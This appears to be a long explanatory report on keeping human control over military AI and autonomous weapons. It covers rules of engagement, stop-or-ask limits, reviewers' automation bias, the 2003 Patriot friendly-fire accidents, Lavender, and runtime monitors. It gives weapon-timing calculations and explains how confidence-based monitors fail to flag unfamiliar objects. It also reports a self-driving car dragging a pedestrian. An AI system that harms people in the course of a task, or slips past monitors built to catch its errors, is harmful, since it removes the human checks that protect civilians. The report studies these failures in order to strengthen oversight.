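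An airliner at cruising height fails the second test, so the ship does not fire at it. A friendly jet that returns low and fast with a broken transponder passes all four, and the ship fires. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at what they identify as hostile, but in Auto-Special, passing these four tests counts as being identified as hostile. A British inquiry into one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which a US battery shot down a Tornado jet, criticised the battery's criteria for identifying missiles as too broad for the threat in Iraq.

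Narrower criteria protect friendly aircraft but may let a real missile through. If the crew raises the speed threshold to 350 metres per second, the jet is safer, but an enemy missile flying at 300 would fall below the threshold. The captain can avoid some of this trade-off with procedures outside the software. For example, friendly pilots can stay above 1,000 metres when approaching the ship, or the crew can apply the statement only to the sector that faces the enemy.

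The status and the mode can also conflict. If headquarters radios "weapons hold" while a ship is in Auto-Special, the order doesn't affect the software until someone enters it, narrows the doctrine statement or turns the mode off. A checklist for changing the status should therefore include the mode.

### Finish in time, or stop or ask

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area has to stop or ask the operator. Its software can't compare the attack with the commander's intentions, only with the limits that someone entered. Those limits need a margin. Suppose a commander permits attacks inside a square two kilometres wide. During a munition's 10-second dive, a vehicle at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres. The munition's position may be wrong by 20 metres, and its fragments are dangerous out to 30. To keep all the effects inside the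 square, the munition should start an attack only if the target is at least 200 metres from the edge:

margin = 150 + 20 + 30 = 200 metres

That leaves a square 1.6 kilometres wide, or 64 per cent of the original area. The time limit needs a margin too, because an attack that has to end by 07:00 and takes 10 seconds can't begin at 06:59:55. Someone has to decide whether the planner or the software subtracts these margins. If the planner and the software's developers each leave it to the other, the munition may hit a vehicle outside the square.

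A weapon can request new instructions from its operator only if it has a working link. According to Just Security, the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight paths even after losing radio contact with their pilots. Without contact, a drone can't get new instructions, so under the directive's rule it would have to break off any attack that ran past its limits.

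US air defenders have two orders for stopping an engagement. After "cease fire", missiles already in flight may continue to their targets, while "hold fire" is an emergency order that includes destroying them in the air if possible. A loitering munition that stops an attack still carries its explosive and has to land, fly home or crash. The directive doesn't specify which, so designers have to decide, and planners need to know where the munition will come down.

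### Precepts for unmanned systems

The Pentagon also has a safety guide for unmanned systems, which sorts its basic rules, or precepts, into programmatic, design and operational ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022) announced an edition dated August 2021, which a team of specialists updated partly to support safety reviews. The 2007 edition had five operational precepts, which in plain words are:

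1. Whoever controls the system should have enough information about the mission to operate it safely.
2. Treat the system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe.
3. Before any task, check that the system is in the state you intended.
4. Load or power up its weapons as late as possible.
5. Let only authorised, qualified and trained people operate or maintain it, using authorised procedures.

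Most of these rules would suit any dangerous machine. They protect the crew and bystanders from a system that is armed too early or in the wrong mode, but only the first rule has much to do with where the weapon goes and what it attacks. A trained crew could verify the system's state, arm it at the last moment and still send it to a road full of buses if their information was out of date.

### A patrol that goes wrong

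In the earlier example of the munition on the road, police have closed the road to civilians until 07:00. The plan is for the munition to patrol its square from 06:00 to 07:00 and attack tanks without requesting approval.

Now suppose a fault delays the launch by 40 minutes. If the operator sets the timer to 60 minutes from launch, as the checklist requires, the munition patrols until 07:40 and spends 40 minutes above a road that is open to civilians. If the operator instead sets it to stop at 07:00, the patrol is just shorter. Both settings give the same result when the launch is on time, so a rehearsal without delays wouldn't show the difference.

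Suppose instead that the launch is on time but the police reopen the road at 06:20. The munition is still within its time and area limits, so those limits don't trigger the directive's stop-or-ask rule. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and the road closure could count as one, but the munition can't detect that the road has reopened.

| Rule | Launch 40 minutes late | Road reopens at 06:20 |
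|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the square | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Stop 60 minutes after launch | Doesn't help | Doesn't help until 07:00 |
| Stop at 07:00 | Solves it | Doesn't help until 07:00 |
| Confirm before launch that the road is closed | Helps only if the crew also asks when it will reopen | Doesn't help, because it was closed at launch |
| Recall the munition if the road reopens | Works if someone tells the operator and the link holds | Works if someone tells the operator and the link holds |
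| Stop unless the operator renews permission every 10 minutes | Works if the operator checks the road each time | Works if the operator checks the road each time |

The target list gives some protection in both cases, since buses aren't on it. But the classifier may mistake a bus for a tank, and a correctly identified tank may have a bus beside it.

Requiring operators to renew permission has an advantage over a recall when the link fails. A recall order would never arrive, and the munition would continue until its timer ran out. Under the renewal rule, the munition loses its permission within 10 minutes if no renewal arrives. However, an enemy can then prevent attacks by jamming the link, so commanders may resist the rule where jamming is common. Operators may also start to renew out of habit, without asking anyone about the road.

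### Are the rules too vague for machines?

Most rules of engagement were written for people, and many of their key terms are hard to program. The US standing rules of 2005 define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, then add that "imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. A sailor can discuss with an officer whether a threat is imminent, but a programmer has to define the term as a numerical threshold. Critics therefore argue that such rules can't control autonomous weapons, or that armed forces should replace them with precise ones.

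Defenders of vague rules usually say that they leave room for judgement. According to Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgement was deliberately vague. Precise rules have problems too. If a ship's software treats any boat approaching at over 30 knots as hostile, it endangers a fisherman racing home ahead of a storm, and an attacker who learns the limit can approach at 28 knots. A sailor might tell the two boats apart by noticing that only one carries fishing nets.

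The reply is convincing only when somebody has the time and information to use that judgement. In an automatic mode, a number replaces the vague term whether or not anyone has discussed it, as with the classifier's 80 per cent. Forces could keep the vague wording for decisions that people make during the mission, and have commanders and lawyers approve each number that replaces a vague term in the software. They would then at least know how the software defined each term on a given day, such as a threshold of 30 knots for "hostile intent".

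### The new US targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, its doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarised a Bloomberg report whose journalists had seen internal documents. Under the earlier procedures, a human operator started each action. The new text envisages AI systems starting some steps themselves, under human supervision.

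A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from military operations. A defence official said the Pentagon's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. The two accounts are compatible because targeting includes many steps before an attack, such as searching images or matching weapons to targets. Outsiders can't tell which of these steps AI may start without seeing the revised text.

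Older US Army doctrine, in the targeting manual FM 3-60, keeps commanders as the final authority on targeting and on how much risk is acceptable, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that this kind of final approval isn't enough, because a person asked to approve or veto a specific strike enters the process far too late.

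Their objection matters more if AI starts the earlier steps. Suppose software decides by itself to search a town for rocket launchers and sends an officer forty possible targets in an hour. The officer can reject any of them but didn't choose the town, the type of target or the pace. Rules that apply only to the final strike wouldn't limit any of these. To control them, a commander has to set an area, a target type and a maximum number of proposals per hour before the search begins.

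## How human checks work and how they fail

However tight the rules of use are, people still have to check individual attacks. They can confirm a target before an attack, watch the attack with the power to stop it, or assess the result before anyone attacks again. According to the Center for War Studies' *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), an earlier document from the AutoPractices Project, people exercise agency over a system only if they can foresee its effects, decide in time and act in a way that changes how it is used. For the three checks, that means roughly this:

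| What the person needs | Confirming the target | Supervising the attack | Assessing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A view of the target and its surroundings that doesn't come from the software's label | A live picture, the weapon's status and the time left | Images taken after the smoke clears, and a record of what the weapon aimed at |
| Time | Usually minutes, but not so long that the scene changes | Seconds | Minutes to days |
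| Authority | To reject a doubtful target without proving that it is civilian | To stop the attack without asking anyone | To block a further attack |
| Control | A weapon that can't fire without approval | A stop command that reaches the weapon | A weapon that can't attack again on its own assessment |

Someone who lacks any of the four can't do the job properly. For example, an officer with good video and plenty of time will probably still approve doubtful targets if the unit expects proof for every rejection.

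A human reviewer can check only the targets that the software shows. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have minutes of fuel left. The reviewer can judge that building, but not the empty depot down the road that the software ranked lower and never displayed.

Supervision depends on attention, which fades over a long shift. Even an alert supervisor can miss an attack when there are too many weapons to watch. Suppose one person watches eight drones, looking at each screen for 3 seconds in turn, so they return to each screen every 24 seconds. If a drone's final dive lasts 10 seconds, about 46 per cent of dives will start and finish between looks at its screen.

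Assessment matters most when a unit wants to attack again. Suppose a unit carries out 100 attacks and destroys the target in 80 of them. If smoke leads the assessor to mistake a quarter of those successes for failures, the unit will attack 20 destroyed targets again, along with the 20 it failed to destroy. By then, people may have come to rescue the wounded. Assessment can also show reviewers that they misidentified a target, such as a bus they approved for attack as a troop carrier.

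### Calling off an attack

An abort procedure has to be short enough to remember under stress. One could look like this:

1. Before launch, the crew agrees on what will trigger an abort, such as a person walking into the picture or a frozen video link.
2. Anyone who sees a trigger says one agreed word.
3. The operator sends the abort order immediately and discusses the reasons later.
4. The weapon returns a signal that it has received the order. If no signal arrives within a second, the operator sends the order again or tries a second link.
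5. The weapon flies to a place that planners chose beforehand, and nobody restarts the attack without a new approval.

The second step gives junior people more authority to stop an attack than to start one. An attack near civilians may need a brigade commander's approval, but the crew should be able to abort it without asking, because the weapon could hit while they wait for an answer.

Crews also need to know when it becomes too late to abort. In the earlier example of a drone diving at 60 metres per second, the order took 1 second to arrive and the drone took 2 seconds to pull away. The last chance to abort is therefore 3 seconds before impact, when the drone is 180 metres from its target. A display that marks this point would keep operators from assuming they can still abort after it.

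### What a reviewer catches

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors, whatever their cause, leaves 10 wrong targets on the list.

Reviewers and software often make the same mistakes, though, as in the earlier example of the fogged lens. If half of the 50 errors mislead the reviewer as well as the software, the reviewer misses those 25. The reviewer catches 20 of the other 25, so 30 wrong targets remain. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now catches only 40 per cent of the errors.

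Reviewers also reject valid targets. If this reviewer rejects 4 per cent of the 950 valid targets, the force loses 38 attacks it was entitled to make. A commander will notice the lost attacks sooner than the wrongful ones, and may press reviewers to be less strict.

Reviewing all 1,000 targets takes about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, or 83 hours at five minutes each. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can do little more than look at what is already on the screen. Five minutes may allow time to check another camera or call a nearby unit. Shorter reviews therefore make the reviewer more likely to repeat the software's mistakes.

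### Experiments with the public

The figure of 80 per cent is invented, and experiments give only a rough idea of the real figure. Most test for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Some also test for *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

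Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. But a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one. The average participant had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so taking advice would have lost them little accuracy.

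Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a much stronger effect in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

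| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants often changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a human-like robot disagreed with them, and 65.1 per cent when a machine that gave its verdict in a text box did.

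Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to model real target identification. Participants could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory, and they never learned which answer was right. Their position was closer to that of a drone operator whose screen shows only the words "military vehicle" than to that of an analyst who can replay the video.

### Experiments with military participants

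Trained people may do better. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

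Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against 52 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though the cadets' 3.9 per cent represents only 20 mistakes.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion to algorithms. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right.

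The cadets were influenced more by how Kahn and colleagues described the adviser than by whether it was a human or an AI. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Outside the laboratory, relying on such descriptions is useful only if the claims about testing are true.

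In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), AI labels made no significant difference when officer cadets decided whether to shoot. The cadets watched filmed scenes in which a person brought out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The finding held both for 54 cadets who saw clear footage and for 27 others who saw blurred footage.

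The cadets made many mistakes that the AI did not cause. One scene showed a person holding an oddly shaped camera. With clear footage, military clothing and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 32 per cent when the person held the camera, compared with 94 per cent when the person held a rifle. About two in three cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera. With clear footage, 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire were correct, compared with 69 per cent of decisions to shoot, which suggests that the cadets shot too readily. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude elsewhere that participants hesitated to shoot, but they appear to have misread their own figures.

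The second group was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the blurred rifle scene, the estimated probability of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest of the military studies. Its abstract, reproduced by the security expert Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this difference, and the team found no automation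 bias.

However, a reviewer who distrusts the software may reject more of its targets without being any better at catching errors, like the operator in the earlier example who rejected one target in ten at random.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The experiments differ from real reviews in ways that could skew the results in either direction. In the aircraft and robot tasks, about half of the advice was wrong. A fielded system may be wrong one time in twenty, and Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate. Participants in those tasks also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but a reviewer usually sees the software's label first. These two differences probably make automation bias look milder than it would be in service.

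The West Point survey was also short, taking a median of 12 minutes, while a reviewer may work long shifts for months. In a civilian example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. One short session can't reveal such a change, and it can't easily reproduce fear, fatigue or anger at an enemy. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would on an ordinary night shift.

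Laboratory tasks are better for comparing designs, such as a text box versus a talking robot, than for predicting how many errors a particular unit will catch. To predict that, the unit has to test its own reviewers on its own system.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly jets in separate accidents, killing three people. They also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements is consistent with the 18 per cent rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

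The first accident happened in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator. Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the jet while following its self-defence rules, and that the failure of the jet's identification equipment had contributed (Caplin, 2004).

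The inquiry found problems with nearly everything the Patriot crew needed for a proper check. Their screen, as MIT Technology Review describes it, showed the computer's conclusions as icons, so they had no independent view of the aircraft. Patriot also sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado didn't, possibly because its equipment had lost power. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the equipment appeared to the jet's crew to be working normally.

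The battery was also working "autonomously". *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, uses this word to mean that the battery lacked the wider air picture, not that the software chose to fire. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the jet as friendly.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early. According to a US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of other air traffic had declined.

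It is less clear which firing mode the batteries used. In semi-automatic mode, the system prompts the crew to respond, while in automatic mode it fires without the crew's input. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), dated the day before the British findings came out, the shoot-downs were believed to have happened in automatic mode. But the British board's criticism of training to engage early suggests that whether the Tornado was shot down still depended on a decision by the crew.

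On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that the system had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had fixed it.

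Putting a person in charge would not have been enough by itself, because a soldier who saw the same icons, received no transponder signal and had the same minute to decide could easily have made the same mistake. People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988. In their account, the Aegis system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. Cruz and colleagues had cited the same accident as a case of too much trust in the machine.

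### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most disputed claims about human checks concern Israel's use of the target-generating system Lavender. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which relies on Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, officers approved targets in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly checked one demographic detail, reportedly that the target was a man, and didn't examine how the system had classified him.

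The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who it said had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also write that the initial reports were probably wrong to say the checks took seconds. They write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

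If so, the important decision came before any officer looked at a target. Suppose a commander accepts nominations that are wrong one time in ten rather than one time in twenty, so that the number of wrong targets per 1,000 doubles from 50 to 100. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors would then miss 60 instead of 30, despite being just as careful.

The time spent reviewing each target matters more when there are many targets. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier's blog, puts Lavender's output at more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Reviewing that many takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. A large staff could complete the longer reviews, so the total doesn't show which account is right. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show this, but Israel hasn't published them.

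Even less is public about more recent operations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. It also reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, had earlier done with 20 people what took about 2,000 in 2003. Cooper's assurance doesn't cover how long people spend on each decision or what information they can see. There appears to be no public investigation of a failed review from 2025 or 2026 that is nearly as detailed as the Patriot inquiries.

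Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about careless approvals. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day. Armed forces have never had to attack every target the law permits, and often they couldn't. If software removes that practical limit, reviewers could approve every target correctly and the destruction would still grow. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany discuss restricting some AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Either rule would give reviewers a reason to reject a target the software identified correctly.

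### Which remedies help most

The example of 1,000 targets allows a rough comparison of remedies. The baseline reviewer misses all 25 errors shared with the software but catches 80 per cent of the rest. All figures assume each review takes five minutes.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets left, out of 50 | Valid targets lost, out of 950 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, same information as the software | 30 | 38 | 83 |
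| The same reviewer, trained to catch every error that isn't shared | 25 | 38 | 83 |
| Two reviewers with the same information, who must both approve | 26 | 74 | 162 |
| One reviewer with an independent source | 10 | 38 | 83 |
| Two reviewers, the second with an independent source | 6 | 74 | 162 |

An *independent sensor* helps most because it reveals errors that even the most careful reviewer could not find in the original image. The table's figures rest on assumptions that favor the sensor, namely that it makes every shared error as easy to catch as the others and takes no extra time to consult. Even so, perfect training with the old information leaves more than twice as many wrong targets as adding the sensor.

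A *second reviewer* doubles the work and adds little if both people look at the same screen. The second reviewer also needs to form an opinion before learning what the first decided, or they may simply agree. To avoid simply agreeing with the software, reviewers could likewise record what they see in the image before its label appears, as participants in the aircraft experiment did.

*Seeded errors* are false targets that supervisors slip into the queue to test whether reviewers notice them. Engineers must make sure that nobody can attack a false target that a reviewer approves by mistake. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate probably lies between about 66 and 90 per cent. But if supervisors plant only obvious errors, they will measure a catch rate of 80 per cent for the reviewer in the example, whose real rate is 40 per cent. The seeded errors therefore need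 to include mistakes that the software has made.

*Training* can help, as the West Point results suggest, but it can also teach the wrong habit. Patriot crews had practised hard for a threat unlike a Tornado. Operators need practice with friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed and with convincing but wrong labels. A short introductory course on AI may even make operators follow its advice too readily. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a modest background in AI followed its advice more than those with hardly any, although comparing different people can't prove that a course would have that effect.

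*Workload limits* cap the number of targets a reviewer can check in a shift. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours per shift and each review takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 72 targets, and 1,000 targets require 14 shifts. A commander who wants all 1,000 reviewed in one day needs 14 reviewers or has to accept fewer targets.

A unit could spend more time checking targets the AI is uncertain about, for example ten minutes on those and three on the others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when AI was confident. Their best policy was to automate the confident cases and have people check the uncertain ones. With weapons, fully automating the confident cases would be dangerous, because classifiers can be confidently wrong.

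Finally, a *default of no attack* protects people when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a team has 20 hours, enough to review 240 of the 1,000 targets at five minutes each. About 12 of those 240 will be wrong, and a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors will leave about 7. Under this default, the other 760 targets are not attacked. If unreviewed targets were approved instead, they would add about 38 mistakes, for a total of about 45. The default works only if the commander doesn't respond to the unreviewed targets by cutting each review to one minute.

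### When a check costs lives

A human check on defenses against fast incoming missiles can lead to more deaths than it prevents. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A software fault caused the failure, not a slow crew, but the case shows how many people one missed missile can kill.

A check that prevented both Patriot shoot-downs in 2003 would have saved three lives. But if each of the nine ballistic missiles would have killed 28 people when missed, the check would have caused more deaths than it prevented once the delay let through more than about one missile in 84. Many of the missiles might have landed harmlessly, which would weaken the case against the check, but a commander can't count on that when a missile is on its way.

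This is why Johnson and colleagues would automate more of the decision as time runs short. But a friendly jet misidentified as a threat also looks like an emergency. The Tornado's crew died because the system had classified their aircraft as a threat that left no time to check.

A commander could also decide when to allow automatic fire by the type of threat, but this depends on the system classifying threats correctly. A ballistic missile comes down on a path that no jet flies, so the rule could allow automatic fire against such tracks and require a person's decision for anything that might be an aircraft. Patriot misclassified White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so this rule would not have saved him. It would be safer if a second radar had to confirm the track before the system fired.

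Anti-radiation missiles pose a similar problem, because a descending jet can resemble one on radar. If the radar crew waits and the track is a missile, it may destroy their radar and kill them, but if they fire and it is a jet, they kill the people aboard. A commander who orders them to wait puts them in more danger to protect the pilots. The commander can reduce the danger to both groups by making sure before the mission that the jets' transponders work and that the battery can receive the wider air picture.

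## How performance is monitored in the field

Checking one attack can't show that a weapon is getting worse. If a drone used to mistake one bus in a hundred for a tank and now mistakes three, each operator still sees mostly correct labels. This decline is called *drift*, a loss of performance as operating conditions become less like those in the training and test data.

Armed forces can look for performance problems in two loops. In the fast loop, software called a monitor tracks the weapon's inputs, confidence and equipment during a mission, and alerts the operator or hands back control when something looks wrong. In the slow loop, people compare records from many missions with the test results to see whether the weapon still performs as it did when officials approved it. The slow loop consists almost entirely of procedures, whereas engineers build most of the fast loop, though its alerts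 help only if somebody acts on them.

### What a monitor can detect

Equipment faults are the easiest to detect, because fixed rules are enough. For example, a monitor can raise an alert if the camera sends no new image for half a second, or if satellite navigation and the drone's motion sensors give positions more than 100 metres apart. These rules can miss a classifier mistaking a bus for a tank, because the equipment is still working normally. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a review of 300 papers, explains that monitors for conventional software use fixed rules, but that predicting a learned model's errors is a different problem.

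One way to predict such errors is to measure how unfamiliar an image is. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar objects usually get similar lists. Engineers can store the lists for the training images and have the monitor calculate how far each new image's list is from the nearest stored one. The monitor raises an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the engineers might set so that 99 per cent of familiar test images pass.

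A monitor that compares the network's feature values for a new image with those from training would probably flag a snowy landscape if the training images showed only sand. A combine harvester is harder to flag because the network learned to keep only the features that separate tanks from the other vehicles in its training data. If the network relies on tracks and a long barrel, a tracked harvester with its unloading pipe extended may produce values very like a tank's, so the monitor may not flag it.

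Another method is a confidence threshold, such as an alert whenever the classifier's confidence falls below 90 per cent. A typical classifier gives every label a raw score z, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

p(tank) = e^z(tank) / (e^z(tank) + e^z(truck) + e^z(bus))

With invented scores, a real tank and a harvester might come out like this:

| Object | Tank score | Truck score | Bus score | Confidence in "tank" |
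|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | 2 | 1 | 97.6% |
| Harvester | 4 | 0 | −1 | 97.6% |

The harvester scores lower than the tank on every label, but the classifier is equally confident about both because the formula uses only the gaps between scores. The formula also has no option for "none of these". A classifier can therefore be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. Mohseni and colleagues concluded that a monitor using these probabilities isn't guaranteed to predict failures. Engineers could make the monitor check the raw scores too, which would catch this harvester but not one that scored 6, 2 and 1.

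Confidence thresholds can't help with an object that the system never detects, because there is no label to score. Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, described such a case in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Her group ran a couple of hundred tests in which recent cars in automatic mode drove towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 miles an hour. One driver-assist system now on sale could not reliably detect the dummy.

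Even when sensors register danger, the software may not use the information. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before it hit her, but it sped up. It braked after detecting her, and its accelerometers registered the impact, but it then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The car already had the information it would have needed to follow a rule such as "after hitting a person, stay still and call an operator".

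### Missed warnings and false alarms

Every threshold is a compromise. Suppose a drone labels 1,000 vehicles during an hour's patrol and gets 20 of them wrong. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical when errors are rare:

| Threshold | Errors flagged, out of 20 | Correct labels flagged, out of 980 | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 10 | 50% |
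| Medium | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| Strict | 19 | 196 | 91% |

The strict setting misses only one error but produces 215 alerts in an hour, or more than three a minute. Few operators would examine each one properly. The number falls if the monitor raises alerts only about vehicles the drone is about to attack. With 30 proposed attacks an hour, the strict setting would give about six false alarms, which an operator could handle.

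Alerts from different parts of a system can also arrive together. Cummings cites an Airbus that had a major engine failure while flying from Singapore to Sydney in 2010, when uncoordinated alarms bombarded the pilots from all sides. In quiet periods, people can lose attention. In a four-hour driving simulation run by her group, participants' brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. Someone who receives an alert in the third hour may need several seconds just to work out what is going on.

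A system can hand back control only if an operator is free to take it. According to Cummings, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 brought Waymo's self-driving cars to a halt while they waited for remote operators, and the city gridlocked. Each car may have stopped for a good reason, but too many needed help at once. A dozen drones that fly into the same snowstorm will also raise their alerts within minutes of each other, so tests of a monitor should use the whole group and the number of operators who will be on duty.

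### Johnson's "metacognition"

Johnson has proposed a broader monitor under the name *metacognition*, which in psychology means thinking about one's own thinking. The AI system would keep track of its surroundings and its own internal state, use both to identify possible failures, then alert the operator and revert to manual operation. Johnson lists 14 capabilities. Several overlap with the methods above, such as estimating uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar situations. Others go further:

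- predicting its own failures and poor performance before they happen;
- judging whether a situation is too complex;
- identifying courses of action that carry a high risk;
- keeping a memory of past errors and near-failures to compare with the present case.

The last item would connect the two loops, because lessons from past missions could trigger an alert during a new one. For example, if a drone had mistaken harvesters for tanks on two earlier flights, the monitor could flag any "tank" in a field at harvest time.

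The proposal is a list of functions with block diagrams, and Johnson's 2022 talk gave no test results for it. The proposal also doesn't specify the monitor's training data. If engineers train the monitor on the same images as the classifier, it may have the same blind spots. Johnson also wants metacognition to enable "self-healing", which is risky in a weapon because a model that adjusts itself in flight is no longer the model that testers examined. Limiting the monitor to warnings, handovers and simple equipment repairs, such as restarting a frozen camera, would avoid this problem.

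### What units need to record

For the slow loop, each use of the weapon should leave a record of:

- the version of the software and the model;
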